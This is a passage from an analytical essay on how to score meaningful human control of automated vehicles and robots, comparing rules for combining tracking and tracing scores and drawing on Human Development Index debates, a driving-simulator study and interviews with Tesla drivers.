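Calvert's 2025 framework is meant for any autonomous system. He considers earlier frameworks for weapons and driving useful starting points, but too specific to their domains to transfer easily. Verhagen and colleagues tried such a transfer, from cars to robots that explore burning buildings under a human operator's supervision. Their robot passes morally sensitive decisions to the operator, such as whether to risk firefighters' lives to save a victim. It makes the other decisions itself, but the operator can step in at any time. The danger is that the robot will misclassify a morally sensitive decision as routine and the operator won't notice.

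To reduce the reliance on impressions, Verhagen and colleagues propose adding measurements from simulated missions:

- For human involvement, they would pause the simulation at random moments and ask the operator what is going on. The share of correct answers measures her awareness.
- For understanding of the system, they would ask similar questions about what the robot is doing. They would also measure how well she steps in when the robot wrongly keeps a moral decision for itself, and use the lower of the two results.
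- For understanding of responsibility, they would interview her afterwards and check how far the outcomes followed firefighting guidelines.

Because only the operator gets these scores, the highest scores can't come from different people. The drawback is that the table leaves out the designer, although one expert in the focus group argued that a designer can also provide meaningful human control.

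Verhagen and colleagues suggest combining the measurements with subjective ratings, but they give no rule for doing so, or for converting a result such as 70 per cent correct answers into a score from 0 to 5. Someone must therefore choose a rule before the cascade can begin.

The choice of measurement also affects what counts as skill. Verhagen and colleagues consider the hit rate, which is the share of the robot's mistakes that the operator catches, and the true discovery rate, which is the share of her interventions that were necessary. Suppose the robot keeps 100 decisions for itself and should have passed 10 of them to the operator. An operator who takes back all 100 has a hit rate of 100 per cent but a true discovery rate of only 10 per cent, and she may understand nothing about the robot. Two of the experts thought that unnecessary interventions don't matter much for meaningful human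 control, since the operator keeps responsibility to herself. That seems fair for control as such, but Verhagen and colleagues want the result to show how well the operator can interact with the robot, and the hit rate alone would give a perfect score to somebody who overrules the robot by reflex. Their proposed method includes both rates, while their planned user study relies on the hit rate.

The evidence for the adapted cascade is still limited. It comes from one online discussion of about an hour and a half among five experts, all of whom had published on meaningful human control. Most found the cascade valuable but imperfect, and none knew a better way to quantify tracing. Their views give some reason to use the cascade, but Verhagen and colleagues had not yet tried their adapted version with operators.

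### What the cascade leaves out

The cascade scores only tracing. The driverless shuttle that drove on when a cyclist appeared could score 5 because its engineer understood the shuttle and her responsibility for it. That score would be correct for tracing, but it would badly mislead a reader who took it as a score for meaningful human control. Calvert's description of the result as a score for the "presence" of control makes this mistake easier.

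One could defend the omission with an argument Verhagen and colleagues take from Veluwenkamp. If tracking concerns normative reasons, those reasons are the same for everybody. The danger to a cyclist is a reason to brake whoever is in charge, so a car's response to it doesn't single out anybody as responsible. Veluwenkamp concludes that tracing alone should determine who is responsible, and Verhagen and colleagues infer that one might only need to measure tracing. This works for finding the person who should answer for an accident, but not for deciding whether a car should be on the road or whether it is under meaningful human control in the Delft sense, which requires both tracking and tracing.

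Dong (2024) measured tracking separately in *Evaluation of MHC in CACC Platooning under Disturbance Scenarios*, a master's thesis at Delft, using data from a road test of cars that drive in a close group and coordinate their speeds by radio. Dong judged how well the group tracked human reasons by its comfort, safety and stability of movement. Disturbances made tracking worse to varying degrees. Tracking could recover afterwards, though the recovery differed by type of disturbance.

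Results like these would be hard to add to the cascade, because Dong's measures come from the movement of vehicles, while the cascade uses impressions on a scale from 0 to 5. Dong's measures also change during a journey, while an engineer's understanding of the car stays much the same. Before combining the two, a rater would have to decide whether to use the car's worst tracking, its average tracking over the trip or its tracking after recovery.

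Adding tracking to the cascade as a fifth aspect wouldn't solve this, because the cascade would keep only the highest score among the people concerned. A car that responds perfectly to its driver but ignores cyclists would get a 5 for tracking. Taking the highest score would also hide failures within one person, as in the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, where the car responded to the driver's immediate intentions but not to his wish to arrive alive.

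Santoni de Sio and colleagues give no rule for combining a tracing score with a tracking score, so a car that scores 5 on one and 2 on the other has no agreed total. Using the lowest score within the cascade doesn't settle whether tracing and tracking should be combined the same way.

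## Can strength on one condition make up for failure on another?

Raters might score two systems from 0 to 5 on tracking and tracing. System P gets 5 for tracking and 1 for tracing. It could be a car that responds to every reason it should, but whose engineers leave responsibility to a driver who has little idea what the car can't do. System Q gets 3 for each condition. Which system is under more meaningful human control depends on how an evaluator combines the scores, and the usual rules give different answers.

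### The rules and what they do to P and Q

Here *a* is the tracking score and *b* is the tracing score:

- arithmetic mean: (a + b) / 2
- geometric mean: √(a × b)
- power mean of order p: ((a^p + b^p) / 2)^(1/p)
- minimum rule: the lower of a and b
- gates: one of the rules above if a ≥ g and b ≥ h, and otherwise no total

The power mean is a family that contains the other means. It equals the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the minimum as p keeps falling. The lower p is, the more the weaker score determines the total. Gates add a separate minimum score for each condition, g for tracking and h for tracing.

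| Rule | P (5, 1) | Q (3, 3) | Tracking Q needs to keep a total of 3 if its tracing falls to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Geometric mean | 2.24 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.67 | 3 | 6, which is off the scale |
| Minimum rule | 1 | 3 | No score is high enough |
| Gates of 2, then arithmetic mean | No total | 3 | 4 |

The last column shows how much tracking must rise to make up for losing one point of tracing. The arithmetic mean depends only on the sum, so tracking must rise by 1. The geometric mean depends on the product, which for Q starts at 3 × 3 = 9. If tracing falls to 2, tracking must rise by 1.5, to 4.5, to restore that product. If tracing falls to 1, tracking must rise much further, to 9. Under the harmonic mean, even the first lost point requires tracking to rise by 3, to 6, which is impossible because the scale ends at 5. Under the minimum rule, the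 total stays at 2 however much tracking improves.

For small changes, a power mean of order p trades (a / b)^(1 − p) points of tracking for each point of tracing. At Q the rate is 1 under every mean because the two scores are equal. At P it is 1 under the arithmetic mean, 5 under the geometric mean and 25 under the harmonic mean. The top of the scale also limits how much tracking can compensate for weak tracing. To reach a total of 3, a system with perfect tracking needs a tracing score of 1 under the arithmetic mean, 1.8 under the geometric mean and about 2.1 under the harmonic mean.

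The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008, illustrates the same difference with two imaginary countries. One scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and the other scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are about 2.14 and 6.

The geometric mean reduces compensation but doesn't eliminate it, though people sometimes claim that it does. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten abilities of an AI system with a weighted geometric mean and calls the result "non-compensatory". But P's geometric mean of 2.24 is higher than that of a system with 2 on both conditions, so P's better tracking more than makes up for its worse tracing. The penalty for one low score also shrinks as the number of scores grows. With ten equally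 weighted scores between 0 and 1, a system with one score of 0.1 and nine of 1 still gets 0.79. Chojecki also sets minimum levels for the separate abilities, which can rule out a system that would pass on the mean alone.

### Does necessity rule out averaging?

The usual objection to averaging tracking and tracing comes from the theory itself:

1. Tracking and tracing are each necessary for meaningful human control.
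2. Nothing can make up for the absence of a necessary condition.
3. Under an averaging rule, a high score on one condition makes up for a low score on the other.
4. So an averaging rule misstates the theory.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say outright that tracking and tracing are each necessary for meaningful human control, and they deny that good tracking can make up for missing tracing. If a condition is necessary, a system that fails it is not under meaningful human control, however well it does on the other condition.

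The third premise follows from arithmetic. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves a general version of it for weighted averages. As long as every dimension has some weight, there are always two possible systems where the one with the higher average is worse on the critical dimension. In the proof, one system gets full marks on everything except the critical dimension, where it gets 0, and the other gets the same middling mark on every dimension. For example, with two equally weighted dimensions scored from 0 to 5, a system with 5 and 0 averages 2.5, and a system with 2 and 2 averages 2.

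Political scientists faced this problem earlier, when scoring countries on democracy. Suppose that everybody in a country may vote but only one party may stand. An index that adds a score for participation to a score for competition would rate the country as half a democracy. Munck and Verkuilen argued in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy* (2002) that the rule for combining attributes should follow from a theory of how the attributes relate to each other. Goertz argued in *Social Science Concepts* (2006) that when a concept consists of necessary conditions, its score should be the lowest score among those conditions. He contrasted such concepts with ones where a case qualifies by having enough features from a list, so that one feature can stand in for another. The Delft definition of meaningful human control consists of necessary conditions, so by Goertz's argument its score should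 be the minimum.

The argument has a gap, because premise 2 concerns an absent condition and premise 3 concerns a low score. A low score means that a condition is absent only if the score falls below a threshold. If a system needs at least 3 for tracing to count as met, then P lacks a necessary condition, and its total of 3 out of 5 does not show this. But suppose one system scores 5 for tracking and 3 for tracing, and another scores 4 for both. Both meet the necessary conditions, so premise 2 does not distinguish between them, and the theory leaves open whether better tracking makes up for weaker tracing. Some universities allow this kind of compensation when they require a minimum mark in mathematics and in English and then admit applicants by their total.

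A defender of the minimum rule could restate necessity to apply at every level, so that a system has control to a given degree only if it has both tracking and tracing to at least that degree. Control could then never exceed the lower score, and any mean of two unequal scores would overstate control because the mean is higher than the lower score. P, for example, could have at most a 1, but the arithmetic mean gives it a 3.

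This version of the argument is valid, but its premise is much stronger than the one Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defend. It also sets only an upper limit on P's control. To show that P's control *equals* 1, the argument also needs the premise that the two conditions are jointly sufficient at every level. The minimum rule also fits poorly with Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' view that improving any of their four design properties brings more control, because under that rule control increases only when the weakest property improves.

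Someone who accepts both conditions as necessary and wants a graded total still has to choose between the minimum and a product. The minimum comes from fuzzy logic, where statements can be partly true and "A and B" is only as true as the less true of A and B. But fuzzy logic also has a version of "and" that multiplies the two degrees of truth. Like the minimum, the product is 0 whenever either condition scores 0, and it ranks systems exactly as the geometric mean does.

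The threshold version fits the Delft papers better. If a system falls below the threshold on either condition, strength on the other cannot make up for it. Above the threshold, this version allows such compensation but does not require it.

Strength on one condition can help with the other, but this doesn't justify averaging them. If a carmaker fixes a car's failure to brake for stationary lorries, tracking improves, and the driver may also deserve a higher rating for understanding the car because she has one fewer weakness to know about. Understanding can also improve tracking. An engineer who knows that a shuttle detects cyclists poorly at dusk can keep it in the depot then, so that it fails fewer cyclists. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that cars that can't interact safely with cyclists and pedestrians could drive in separate lanes. The ratings already reflect this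 help, so letting the high score offset the low one would count it twice.

### The case against the minimum rule

A third system, R, scores 1 for tracking and 1 for tracing. Under the minimum rule, P and R both get 1. But P responds to cyclists, traffic rules and its driver's wishes, while R barely responds to anybody. If a carmaker turned R into P, everybody on the road would benefit greatly, but the overall score would still be 1.

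How bad this is depends on what the total is for. If a system with a tracing score of 1 isn't under meaningful human control at all, then P and R are alike in that respect, and P is just a safer car. The Delft theory allows for safe systems that nobody controls, so a score for control can ignore the difference. But the total would be a poor guide for a reader choosing between cars, or for a designer checking whether her work has made any difference.

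A simple fix is to compare the lowest scores first and, if they are equal, the next lowest. P then ranks above R, because 5 is higher than 1, and Q still ranks above P. This method ranks the designs without giving them total scores, which is enough for choosing between them.

A harder problem for the minimum rule is that it can reward a designer for giving up a lot on the stronger condition to gain a little on the weaker one. Suppose that P's maker simplifies the car so that drivers understand it a little better, but this makes it much worse at responding to cyclists. Its tracking score falls from 5 to 2, and its tracing score rises from 1 to 2. The minimum rises from 1 to 2, so the evaluator reports an improvement, although the arithmetic mean falls from 3 to 2. The geometric mean also falls, from 2.24 to 2, but it would have stayed at 2 if the car had started from 4 and 1. People adopt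 the minimum and the geometric mean so that strength on one condition can't make up for weakness on the other, but under both rules a small gain on the weaker condition can make up for a large loss on the stronger one.

A minimum also depends on a single score, so one rater's mistake can determine the total.

### What happened when the Human Development Index changed its rule

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) faced this question with its Human Development Index, which has ranked countries on a combination of life expectancy, schooling and income since 1990. UNDP converts each into a score between 0 and 1. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three scores, and critics objected that a country could fully make up for a low score on one dimension with a high score on another. Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010), in a research paper for UNDP, proposed the geometric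 mean as a more sensible way to combine the scores, and UNDP adopted it in that year's report.

The UN's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* presents the new formula as an answer to one of the most serious criticisms of the old one. In its example, China scored 0.847 for life expectancy, 0.589 for education and 0.584 for income. The geometric mean of these scores is 0.663, and the arithmetic mean would have been 0.673. The new formula lowered the values most for countries with uneven scores but had only a moderate effect on ranks. The note adds that any index that rises with each of its components allows some substitution between them. The minimum avoids substitution only because it doesn't rise with each component, which is also its flaw in the case of P and R.

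In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income would keep a country's index constant under the new formula if life expectancy fell by a year. For Zimbabwe, the poorest country, it was 51 cents per person per year, less than 0.3 per cent of average income. A policy that raised income by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would therefore raise Zimbabwe's index. In the richest countries, a year of life was worth about $9,000. The value in the richest country was more than 17,000 times the value in the poorest, although its income was only 460 times as high.

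Under the geometric mean, an extra year of life raises a country's index by the index divided by 3 × (life expectancy − 20), where 20 is the minimum that UNDP set. Zimbabwe had an index of 0.14 and a life expectancy of 47, so an extra year added 0.14 / (3 × 27), or about 0.0017. Under an arithmetic mean with the same limits, it would have added about 0.0053 in every country. Zimbabwe's income score was close to 0, which lowered its whole index and so reduced what gains in health or education could add.

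Ravallion, in *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, showed what Zimbabwe would have needed under the new formula to match the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one place above it. It would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years, 41 years of schooling, or an annual income of about $240 per person, roughly halfway between its own income and Congo's. UNDP had created the index partly to draw attention away from economic growth, but the new formula made growth the only feasible way for the bottom-ranked country to move up.

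Critics also complained that the change made Africa look worse, as in *The First Law of Development Stats* (NYU DRI, 2010), a post from a research institute at New York University. Rodríguez, UNDP's head of research for the report, replied on the same site in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010). He calculated that Africa's index was 62.3 per cent of the world's under the new formula and would have been 64.1 per cent under the old one, a difference he considered small. *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (NYU DRI, 2010) held the data constant and found a sizeable drop for countries with low scores, most of them in Africa.

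Rodríguez also argued that it is a mistake to read the trade-offs as the value of a life. The index measures people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, and in his view the differences in the rates show only that extra income adds little to capabilities in rich countries. An evaluator of human control could similarly argue that the geometric mean describes how tracking and tracing produce control, rather than valuing tracing at five times tracking.

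That defence needs evidence about how the parts produce the whole. An extra thousand dollars plausibly does less for a rich person's capabilities than for a poor person's, but there is no comparable reason to think that a point of tracing is worth five points of tracking at P and one at Q. Those numbers come only from the formula. Even an index meant only to describe will guide action once a government or a carmaker tries to improve its score, so Ravallion seems right that its makers should decide which trade-offs they can accept before they choose a formula.

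An index with more sensible trade-offs can give less sensible rankings. Ravallion, in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, warned that most users wouldn't notice how much the new formula had reduced the weight on long life in poor countries, and he proposed another index to replace it. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* reports that the replacement has more sensible trade-offs but that the Human Development Index gives more sensible rankings. P and Q show the same tension. The arithmetic mean always trades points one for one, but it ranks P level with Q. The minimum rule ranks Q first, as the theory suggests, but its trade-offs are so extreme that a car can lose three points of tracking and still end up with a higher score.

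UNDP kept the geometric mean. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, still called Ravallion's criticism compelling, and Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* page describes the same formula today. But UNDP changed the education score from a geometric mean of two measures of schooling in 2010 to their arithmetic mean now. An index can therefore use different rules at different levels. An evaluator might average a car's responses to cyclists at noon and in the rain to get a success rate, but refuse to average its response to cyclists with its response to the driver.

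### What a 2 has to mean

UNDP's scores were at least based on quantities measured in years and dollars. Ratings of tracing are only ordinal, so the steps between them may be unequal, but an average treats them as equal.

P and Q tie under the arithmetic mean only because the six levels are labelled 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the step from 2 to 3 is really the largest, and labels of 0, 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5 would describe the levels better. Q's average is then 4 and P's is 3. With labels of 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3.5 and 5, Q's average is 2 and P's is still 3. Both sets of labels keep the levels in the same order, so we can't choose between them from the ratings alone, yet P scores lower than Q with the first set and higher with the second. When researchers average dozens of ratings, the effects of uneven steps may partly cancel out, but two scores are too few for that.

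Another problem with the geometric mean is that it depends on where zero is. UNDP acknowledges in its note that the minimum values affect percentage comparisons between countries, though the maximum values don't, so it looked for natural zeros, such as no schooling. For income it used $163, the lowest figure on record for any country, set by Zimbabwe in 2008. That choice is a large part of why Zimbabwe's income score was almost 0. A scale for tracing has no natural zero. On a scale from 0 to 5, a system that scores 5 and 0 has a geometric mean of 0 and ranks below a system that scores 1 and 1. If the raters had numbered the same six levels from 1 to 6, the first system would score 6 and 1 and the second 2 and 2. Their geometric means would be 2.45 and 2, and the order would reverse.

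Evaluators may also be tempted to replace a zero with a small number, and the choice of number can greatly change the result. For its index of gender inequality, UNDP recorded countries with no women in parliament as having 0.1 per cent, because the geometric mean can't handle a zero. If an evaluator replaced a tracing score of 0 with 0.1, a car with perfect tracking would get an overall score of 0.71. If the evaluator used 0.5 instead, the car would get 1.58.

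The minimum rule, like the cascade, avoids the problem of distances, but it works only if a 2 means the same on every scale. That is hard to ensure when one score may come from a vehicle's movements and the other from an interview with its driver. If a tracking score of 3 were as bad as a tracing score of 0, Q's weakest point would be worse than P's, and the order would flip. Raters could tie the levels to a shared standard, for example by agreeing that 3 is the lowest score on either scale at which it would be fair to hold somebody responsible.

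Another approach avoids both assumptions. Munda and Nardo (2009), in *Noncompensatory/nonlinear composite indicators for ranking countries*, argue that the weights in an ordinary average set the rate at which one indicator can be traded for another, and don't express how important each indicator is. They propose comparing cases in pairs and adding up, for each pair, the weights of the indicators on which each case is ahead. The overall ranking is the one that these comparisons support best. Because the method uses only the order of cases on each indicator, a large lead counts for no more than a small one.

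For P and Q, however, the method gives a tie, because each is ahead on one condition. If the evaluator split tracing into understanding the system and understanding responsibility, and P scored 1 on both, Q would win by two indicators to one. So this rule is non-compensatory in that the size of a lead doesn't matter, but it doesn't ensure that the winner meets every necessary condition. A system with no tracing at all could still win if tracking had enough indicators.

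### Gates when nobody knows the threshold

Gates require less from the ratings than any of the other rules. An evaluator needs to know only whether tracking and tracing each reach their own minimum, so the distances between levels and comparisons between the two scales don't matter for passing. Gates also fit the threshold version of the theory. Lonkar similarly allows a composite score to rank systems that have met every critical requirement, but not to decide whether they have met them.

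Showing that a system passes a gate can take a lot of evidence. Lonkar calculates that an evaluator must see about 2,995 independent cases without an error to be 95 per cent confident that errors occur in fewer than one case in a thousand. If the gate for tracking concerned a car's failures to respond to cyclists, an evaluator who saw no failures in fifty staged encounters could conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 6 per cent.

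For systems that pass the gates, the evaluator still has to choose a rule for combining the scores, and the theory doesn't supply one. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (Shin, 2026) shows an honest way to handle this. Shin's index of national capacity multiplies a country's opportunity to use AI by the quality of its AI governance, so that neither counts for much without the other. Data from 144 countries didn't support a statistical interaction between the two. Shin kept the product as a planning rule, said it was not a finding about causes, gave the formula for the trade-off and reported the components separately. An evaluator of human control who lets tracking offset tracing above the gates could at least publish the rate at which it does so.

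The drawback of gates is that a single point on one condition can decide whether a system gets a total, even if it scores high on the other. With both gates at 3, a system that scores 5 on tracking and 2 on tracing gets no total, while a system that scores 3 on both gets one. That would be acceptable if 3 were known to be the point where somebody becomes fit to bear responsibility, but nobody has established where that point is.

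The minimum rule is useful here even if it isn't the right measure of control. If both scales use the same levels, a system's lowest score is the highest common gate it would pass. P passes a gate of 1 and no higher, and Q passes any gate up to 3. An evaluator can report the lowest score without choosing a threshold. A regulator who later sets the gate at 2 will know that P fails and Q passes, and one who sets it at 4 will know that both fail.

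## Do indicators of human control rise and fall together?

The rules for combining scores disagree only when a system does well on one indicator and badly on another. If indicators of human control always rose and fell together, an average and a minimum would rank systems in the same order, and evaluators could use whichever was easier to explain. Evidence on whether they do comes from a simulator experiment in which drivers rated several aspects of control after every drive, and from interviews with people who use Tesla's automated features on real roads.

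### Signs of control and parts of control

A doctor who takes a patient's temperature in the mouth and in the ear is using reflective measurement, in which the indicators are effects of one underlying quantity. The patient's temperature affects both readings, so they should rise and fall together. Each reading contains some error, and averaging the two reduces it. If the ear thermometer regularly disagreed with other thermometers, the doctor would suspect a fault and stop using it.

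In formative measurement, the indicators are parts that together make up the concept. The Human Development Index works this way. A country's income can rise while its life expectancy falls, without either figure being wrong. If UNDP dropped schooling because it correlated poorly with income, the index would no longer measure the same thing.

When indicators are signs of one underlying quantity, their sum estimates that quantity, and a strong correlation between them is evidence that adding them makes sense. When they are different parts of a concept, they need not correlate at all. Adding them then needs another justification, such as an argument for how to weigh the parts against each other, and the sum can stay flat while one part improves and another gets worse.

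Psychologists often check a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises as the answers correlate more strongly. This check suits questions whose answers all reflect a single quantity. If the questions instead cover different parts of a concept, an evaluator who deletes some of them to raise alpha could drop a necessary condition from the measure.

The Delft theory divides meaningful human control into two conditions, tracking and tracing. A car can meet either condition and fail the other, so there is no reason to expect their scores to correlate. Within a condition, some indicators may measure the same thing. For example, five questions about whether a driver knows her car's weak points would all draw on the same knowledge, so their average would be a better estimate than any single answer.

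An evaluator can't tell from correlation alone which kind of indicator they have. A driver in a good mood may give high marks for everything, and a carmaker with a large budget may do well on both tracking and tracing.

### Rating control in a simulator

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator with a steering wheel that could push back. The car travelled along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, and drivers controlled only the steering. They had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. In every automated drive, the automation failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, whom the car would hit unless the driver intervened.

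The drivers tried two ways of dividing the steering with the automation. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turn the wheel at the same time, and the driver feels the automation's force through it. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. The automation stops steering when the driver turns the wheel with more than a slight force, and gradually takes over again once the driver has eased off for more than a second. Each driver did one manual drive and then four drives in each automated mode, in random order.

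After each automated drive, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. George and colleagues tied five of them to the four properties that the Delft researchers had proposed for designers:

- One statement, about having sufficient control, stood for ability and authority.
- Three stood for compatible pictures of the task: the car understood my intentions, I understood the car's behaviour, and we were working towards the same goal.
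- One, about feeling responsible, stood for the link between the car's actions and a responsible person.

The other two statements were about safety and trust. No question covered the moral operational design domain, because it was the same in both modes.

George and colleagues also recorded nine measures of driving, such as how quickly the driver reacted to the failure and how much the driver and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions, which they call steering conflict. For each rating, they fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates how the rating changes with each measure while the other measures stay the same. The model gives each driver a separate baseline because some people rate more generously than others. A negative slope means the rating fell as the measure rose.

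They had predicted 15 links between particular ratings and measures of driving behaviour. One prediction held, as drivers felt less understood by the car when there was more steering conflict (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). Another link was statistically significant but in the opposite direction to the prediction, and the other 13 did not show up clearly. The analysis related each rating to driving behaviour rather than to the other ratings, so it tests only indirectly whether the ratings move together. But if the ratings were signs of one quantity, a change in driving that shifted one should shift the others the same way.

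### What an average of the ratings would hide

An exploratory analysis split the drives by mode. Under shared control, more conflict was associated with a *higher* rating for sufficient control (0.39). Suryana's dissertation, which contains an earlier analysis of the same experiment, gives the slopes for every rating. The table shows the slopes for steering conflict, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05. The last row is the average of the five slopes above it, which is very nearly the slope an evaluator would find by averaging the ratings first.

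| Rating | Both modes | Shared control | Traded control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient control | 0.07 | 0.39* | −0.10 |
| The car understood me | −0.34* | −0.04 | −0.44* |
| I understood the car | −0.13 | 0.19 | −0.22 |
| Working together | −0.11 | 0.18 | −0.10 |
| Responsible | −0.17 | 0.16 | −0.27* |
| Average of the five | −0.14 | 0.17 | −0.23 |

The confirmed link of −0.34 and the exploratory one of 0.39 do not cancel out, even though their average is about 0.02, because they come from different sets of drives. The −0.34 covers both modes and mostly reflects traded control. Under shared control alone, conflict made almost no difference to whether drivers felt understood. In that mode, one indicator rose with conflict while another barely changed. A designer who saw only the average of 0.17 might conclude that slightly more conflict between car and driver modestly improves control in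 every respect.

Combining the modes also hides opposite trends. The average rises with conflict under shared control and falls with it under traded control, so the combined figure of −0.14 describes neither mode. Suryana similarly warns that the combined model for responsibility may hide opposite effects in the two modes. However, the drivers' comments don't match the slopes. One driver reported feeling less responsible when forced into certain moves under shared control, but the slope for that mode is positive.

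The ratings cancel out more clearly when compared with how far the car strayed from the automation's planned path. Across both modes, the further it strayed, the lower drivers rated their control (slope −0.19, p < 0.05) and the more they trusted the car (0.24, p < 0.05). Ratings for feeling understood and working together also tended to rise (0.12 and 0.17). The average slope for the five ratings in the table is 0.02, so an evaluator who had averaged them into one score would report that straying from the path made no difference.

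George and colleagues had predicted that drivers who took over more often would feel less understood and less as if they were working with the car, but more responsible, because each takeover gave them more influence over the car's path. The slopes were −0.02 for feeling understood, −0.18 for working with the car and 0.18 for responsibility. All three went in the predicted direction, but none was statistically significant. Even without significant results, anyone who finds the prediction plausible has a reason not to treat these ratings as signs of one quantity.

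The exploratory results are weak evidence. George and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, because they preferred false leads to missed ones, and they offer the results as ideas for later experiments. For shared control, Suryana's chart contains 63 slopes, three of which have p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce. The 0.39 is one of the three, and it needs a new experiment before anybody relies on it. The two modes also had separate models, so the analysis did not directly test whether their slopes differ.

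Adding up the ratings has another drawback, which doesn't depend on any slope. Drivers gave fairly high ratings for responsibility in both modes, and George and colleagues think telling drivers beforehand that they were responsible was enough to make them feel it, even where the car's limits might have kept them from acting on it. Suppose one driver rates her control at 6 and her responsibility at 6, and another rates them at 3 and 9. Both total 12, but the second driver feels answerable for a car she can hardly control, which is the mismatch between responsibility and ability that the Delft properties were meant to prevent. Feeling more responsible makes her situation worse, yet it raises the car's score.

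### Feeling in control and reacting in time

The later drivers reacted to the failure, the more control they reported (slope 0.24, p = 0.014), the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. This result is less secure than the one about feeling understood. Suryana's analysis applied stricter significance thresholds to allow for the number of tests, and the conflict result meets them but the reaction-time result does not.

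For reaction time, the slopes for all five ratings are positive, ranging from 0.03 to 0.24 with an average of 0.12. Averaging the ratings would therefore give a higher human control score to drives in which the driver was slower to steer away from the motorcyclist. An evaluator who checked only whether the ratings moved together would miss this problem, because the disagreement is between the ratings and the behaviour. She would need to collect both to see it.

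One explanation is that drivers who feel in control become complacent and react late. George and colleagues doubt this because drivers under shared control both felt more in control and reacted faster than under traded control. But that comparison doesn't rule out complacency. The slope of 0.24 compares drives with the mode held constant, and drivers could become complacent within each mode even if one mode keeps them more alert overall. George and colleagues suggest instead that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, and that a bigger correction makes drivers feel more in control. The results fit both explanations.

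The two comparisons also show that the relationship between indicators can depend on whether we compare modes or individual drives. Reaction speed and felt control improved together from one mode to the other but moved in opposite directions among drives in the same mode. An evaluator ranking cars needs to know how indicators relate across cars, while one monitoring a driver needs to know how they relate from drive to drive. Correlations found in one setting may not hold in the other.

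Most indicators favoured shared control over traded control. With shared control, drivers reacted faster, used less force at the wheel and had more time left before a collision. After allowing for driving behaviour, Suryana estimates that traded control scored lower on all seven ratings. The gap was about 1.0 for sufficient control, 0.9 for understanding the car and 0.8 for working together. It was smaller and not statistically significant for feeling understood (0.4) and responsibility (0.3). An average of the ratings would therefore favour the same mode as most of the individual ratings. But with only two designs, any pair of indicators must either agree completely or disagree completely. Testing whether indicators correlate across designs would require many more designs.

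A rating can also rise when what it is meant to measure is absent. The automation in the experiment followed a recorded path and never adapted to the driver's intentions, so it didn't understand the drivers. They still felt better understood when there was less steering conflict. George and colleagues accept that a feeling of control doesn't show that the conditions for control are met, and they present the study as a trial of a method rather than a judgment of the two modes.

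The sample is another reason for caution, because all 24 drivers were aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft. With so few people, the study could easily have missed real links between indicators. Most properties had one question or none, and the question about responsibility covered only whether drivers felt responsible, not whether an investigator could trace a decision afterwards. Engineers, regulators and other road users did not take part, so the results concern only the driver's side of control and can't show how an engineer's understanding relates to anything the driver feels.

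### What Tesla drivers said about tracking

*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) covered a larger group of drivers, on real roads, but had no measurements of their driving. It reanalysed 103 interviews with users of two Tesla systems, leaving out four that were in German. Drivers mostly described using Autopilot, the more familiar system, on motorways. Full Self-Driving Beta could also change lanes off the motorway, make turns and follow a route, and Tesla gave it only to selected drivers in the United States and Canada. Both systems required the driver to supervise.

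To assess tracking, the researchers asked whether four safety features met the expectations of the carmaker and of the driver. A feature met the carmaker's expectations if it behaved as Tesla had publicly described, and the driver's if she spoke of feeling safe or trusting it.

In more than 80 per cent of instances each, blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance worked as described and the driver viewed them positively, but sunlight could blind the cameras that watched the blind spot. Automatic emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. Drivers described crashes that these features had prevented, but also braking for obstacles that weren't there, failures to detect debris on the road and false alarms when the software restarted.

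The two indicators of tracking diverged in only one direction. Some features worked as described but left drivers unhappy, as when a warning sounded for a car about 200 metres ahead or the lane feature steered too close to parked vehicles. The researchers found no case of a feature malfunctioning while the driver felt safe with it.

An earlier analysis of the same interviews, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), did find such cases. It examined whether the car did what the driver wanted in four driving tasks, including braking and changing lanes. In 7 of the 26 instances where drivers described the car's braking as safe, it had not braked as they wanted. Across the four tasks, drivers called the car safe or unsafe in 50 instances where it failed to do what they wanted, and in 13 of these they felt safe. One driver explained that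 he almost always kept his foot on the accelerator so that he could quickly override sudden braking.

In their 2024 analysis, the researchers compared feelings of safety with tracking, whereas in 2025 they used those feelings as evidence that the car tracked the driver's expectations. Under the 2025 rule, the comment from the driver with his foot on the accelerator could count towards the car's tracking score, although he felt safe because he was ready to correct the car. His comment is stronger evidence of his ability to step in, which belongs under tracing. An evaluator who files it under tracking will make the two conditions look more alike than they are. Counting it under both would build in a correlation between them and give one fact double weight.

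### Drivers who trusted the car and watched it less

For tracing, the 2025 study considered only the driver, because Tesla holds the driver responsible. Under the criteria, which came from Tesla's instructions, the driver must know to stay alert and keep both hands on the wheel, be able to correct the car, and accept responsibility for it. The researchers kept only answers that at least five drivers gave.

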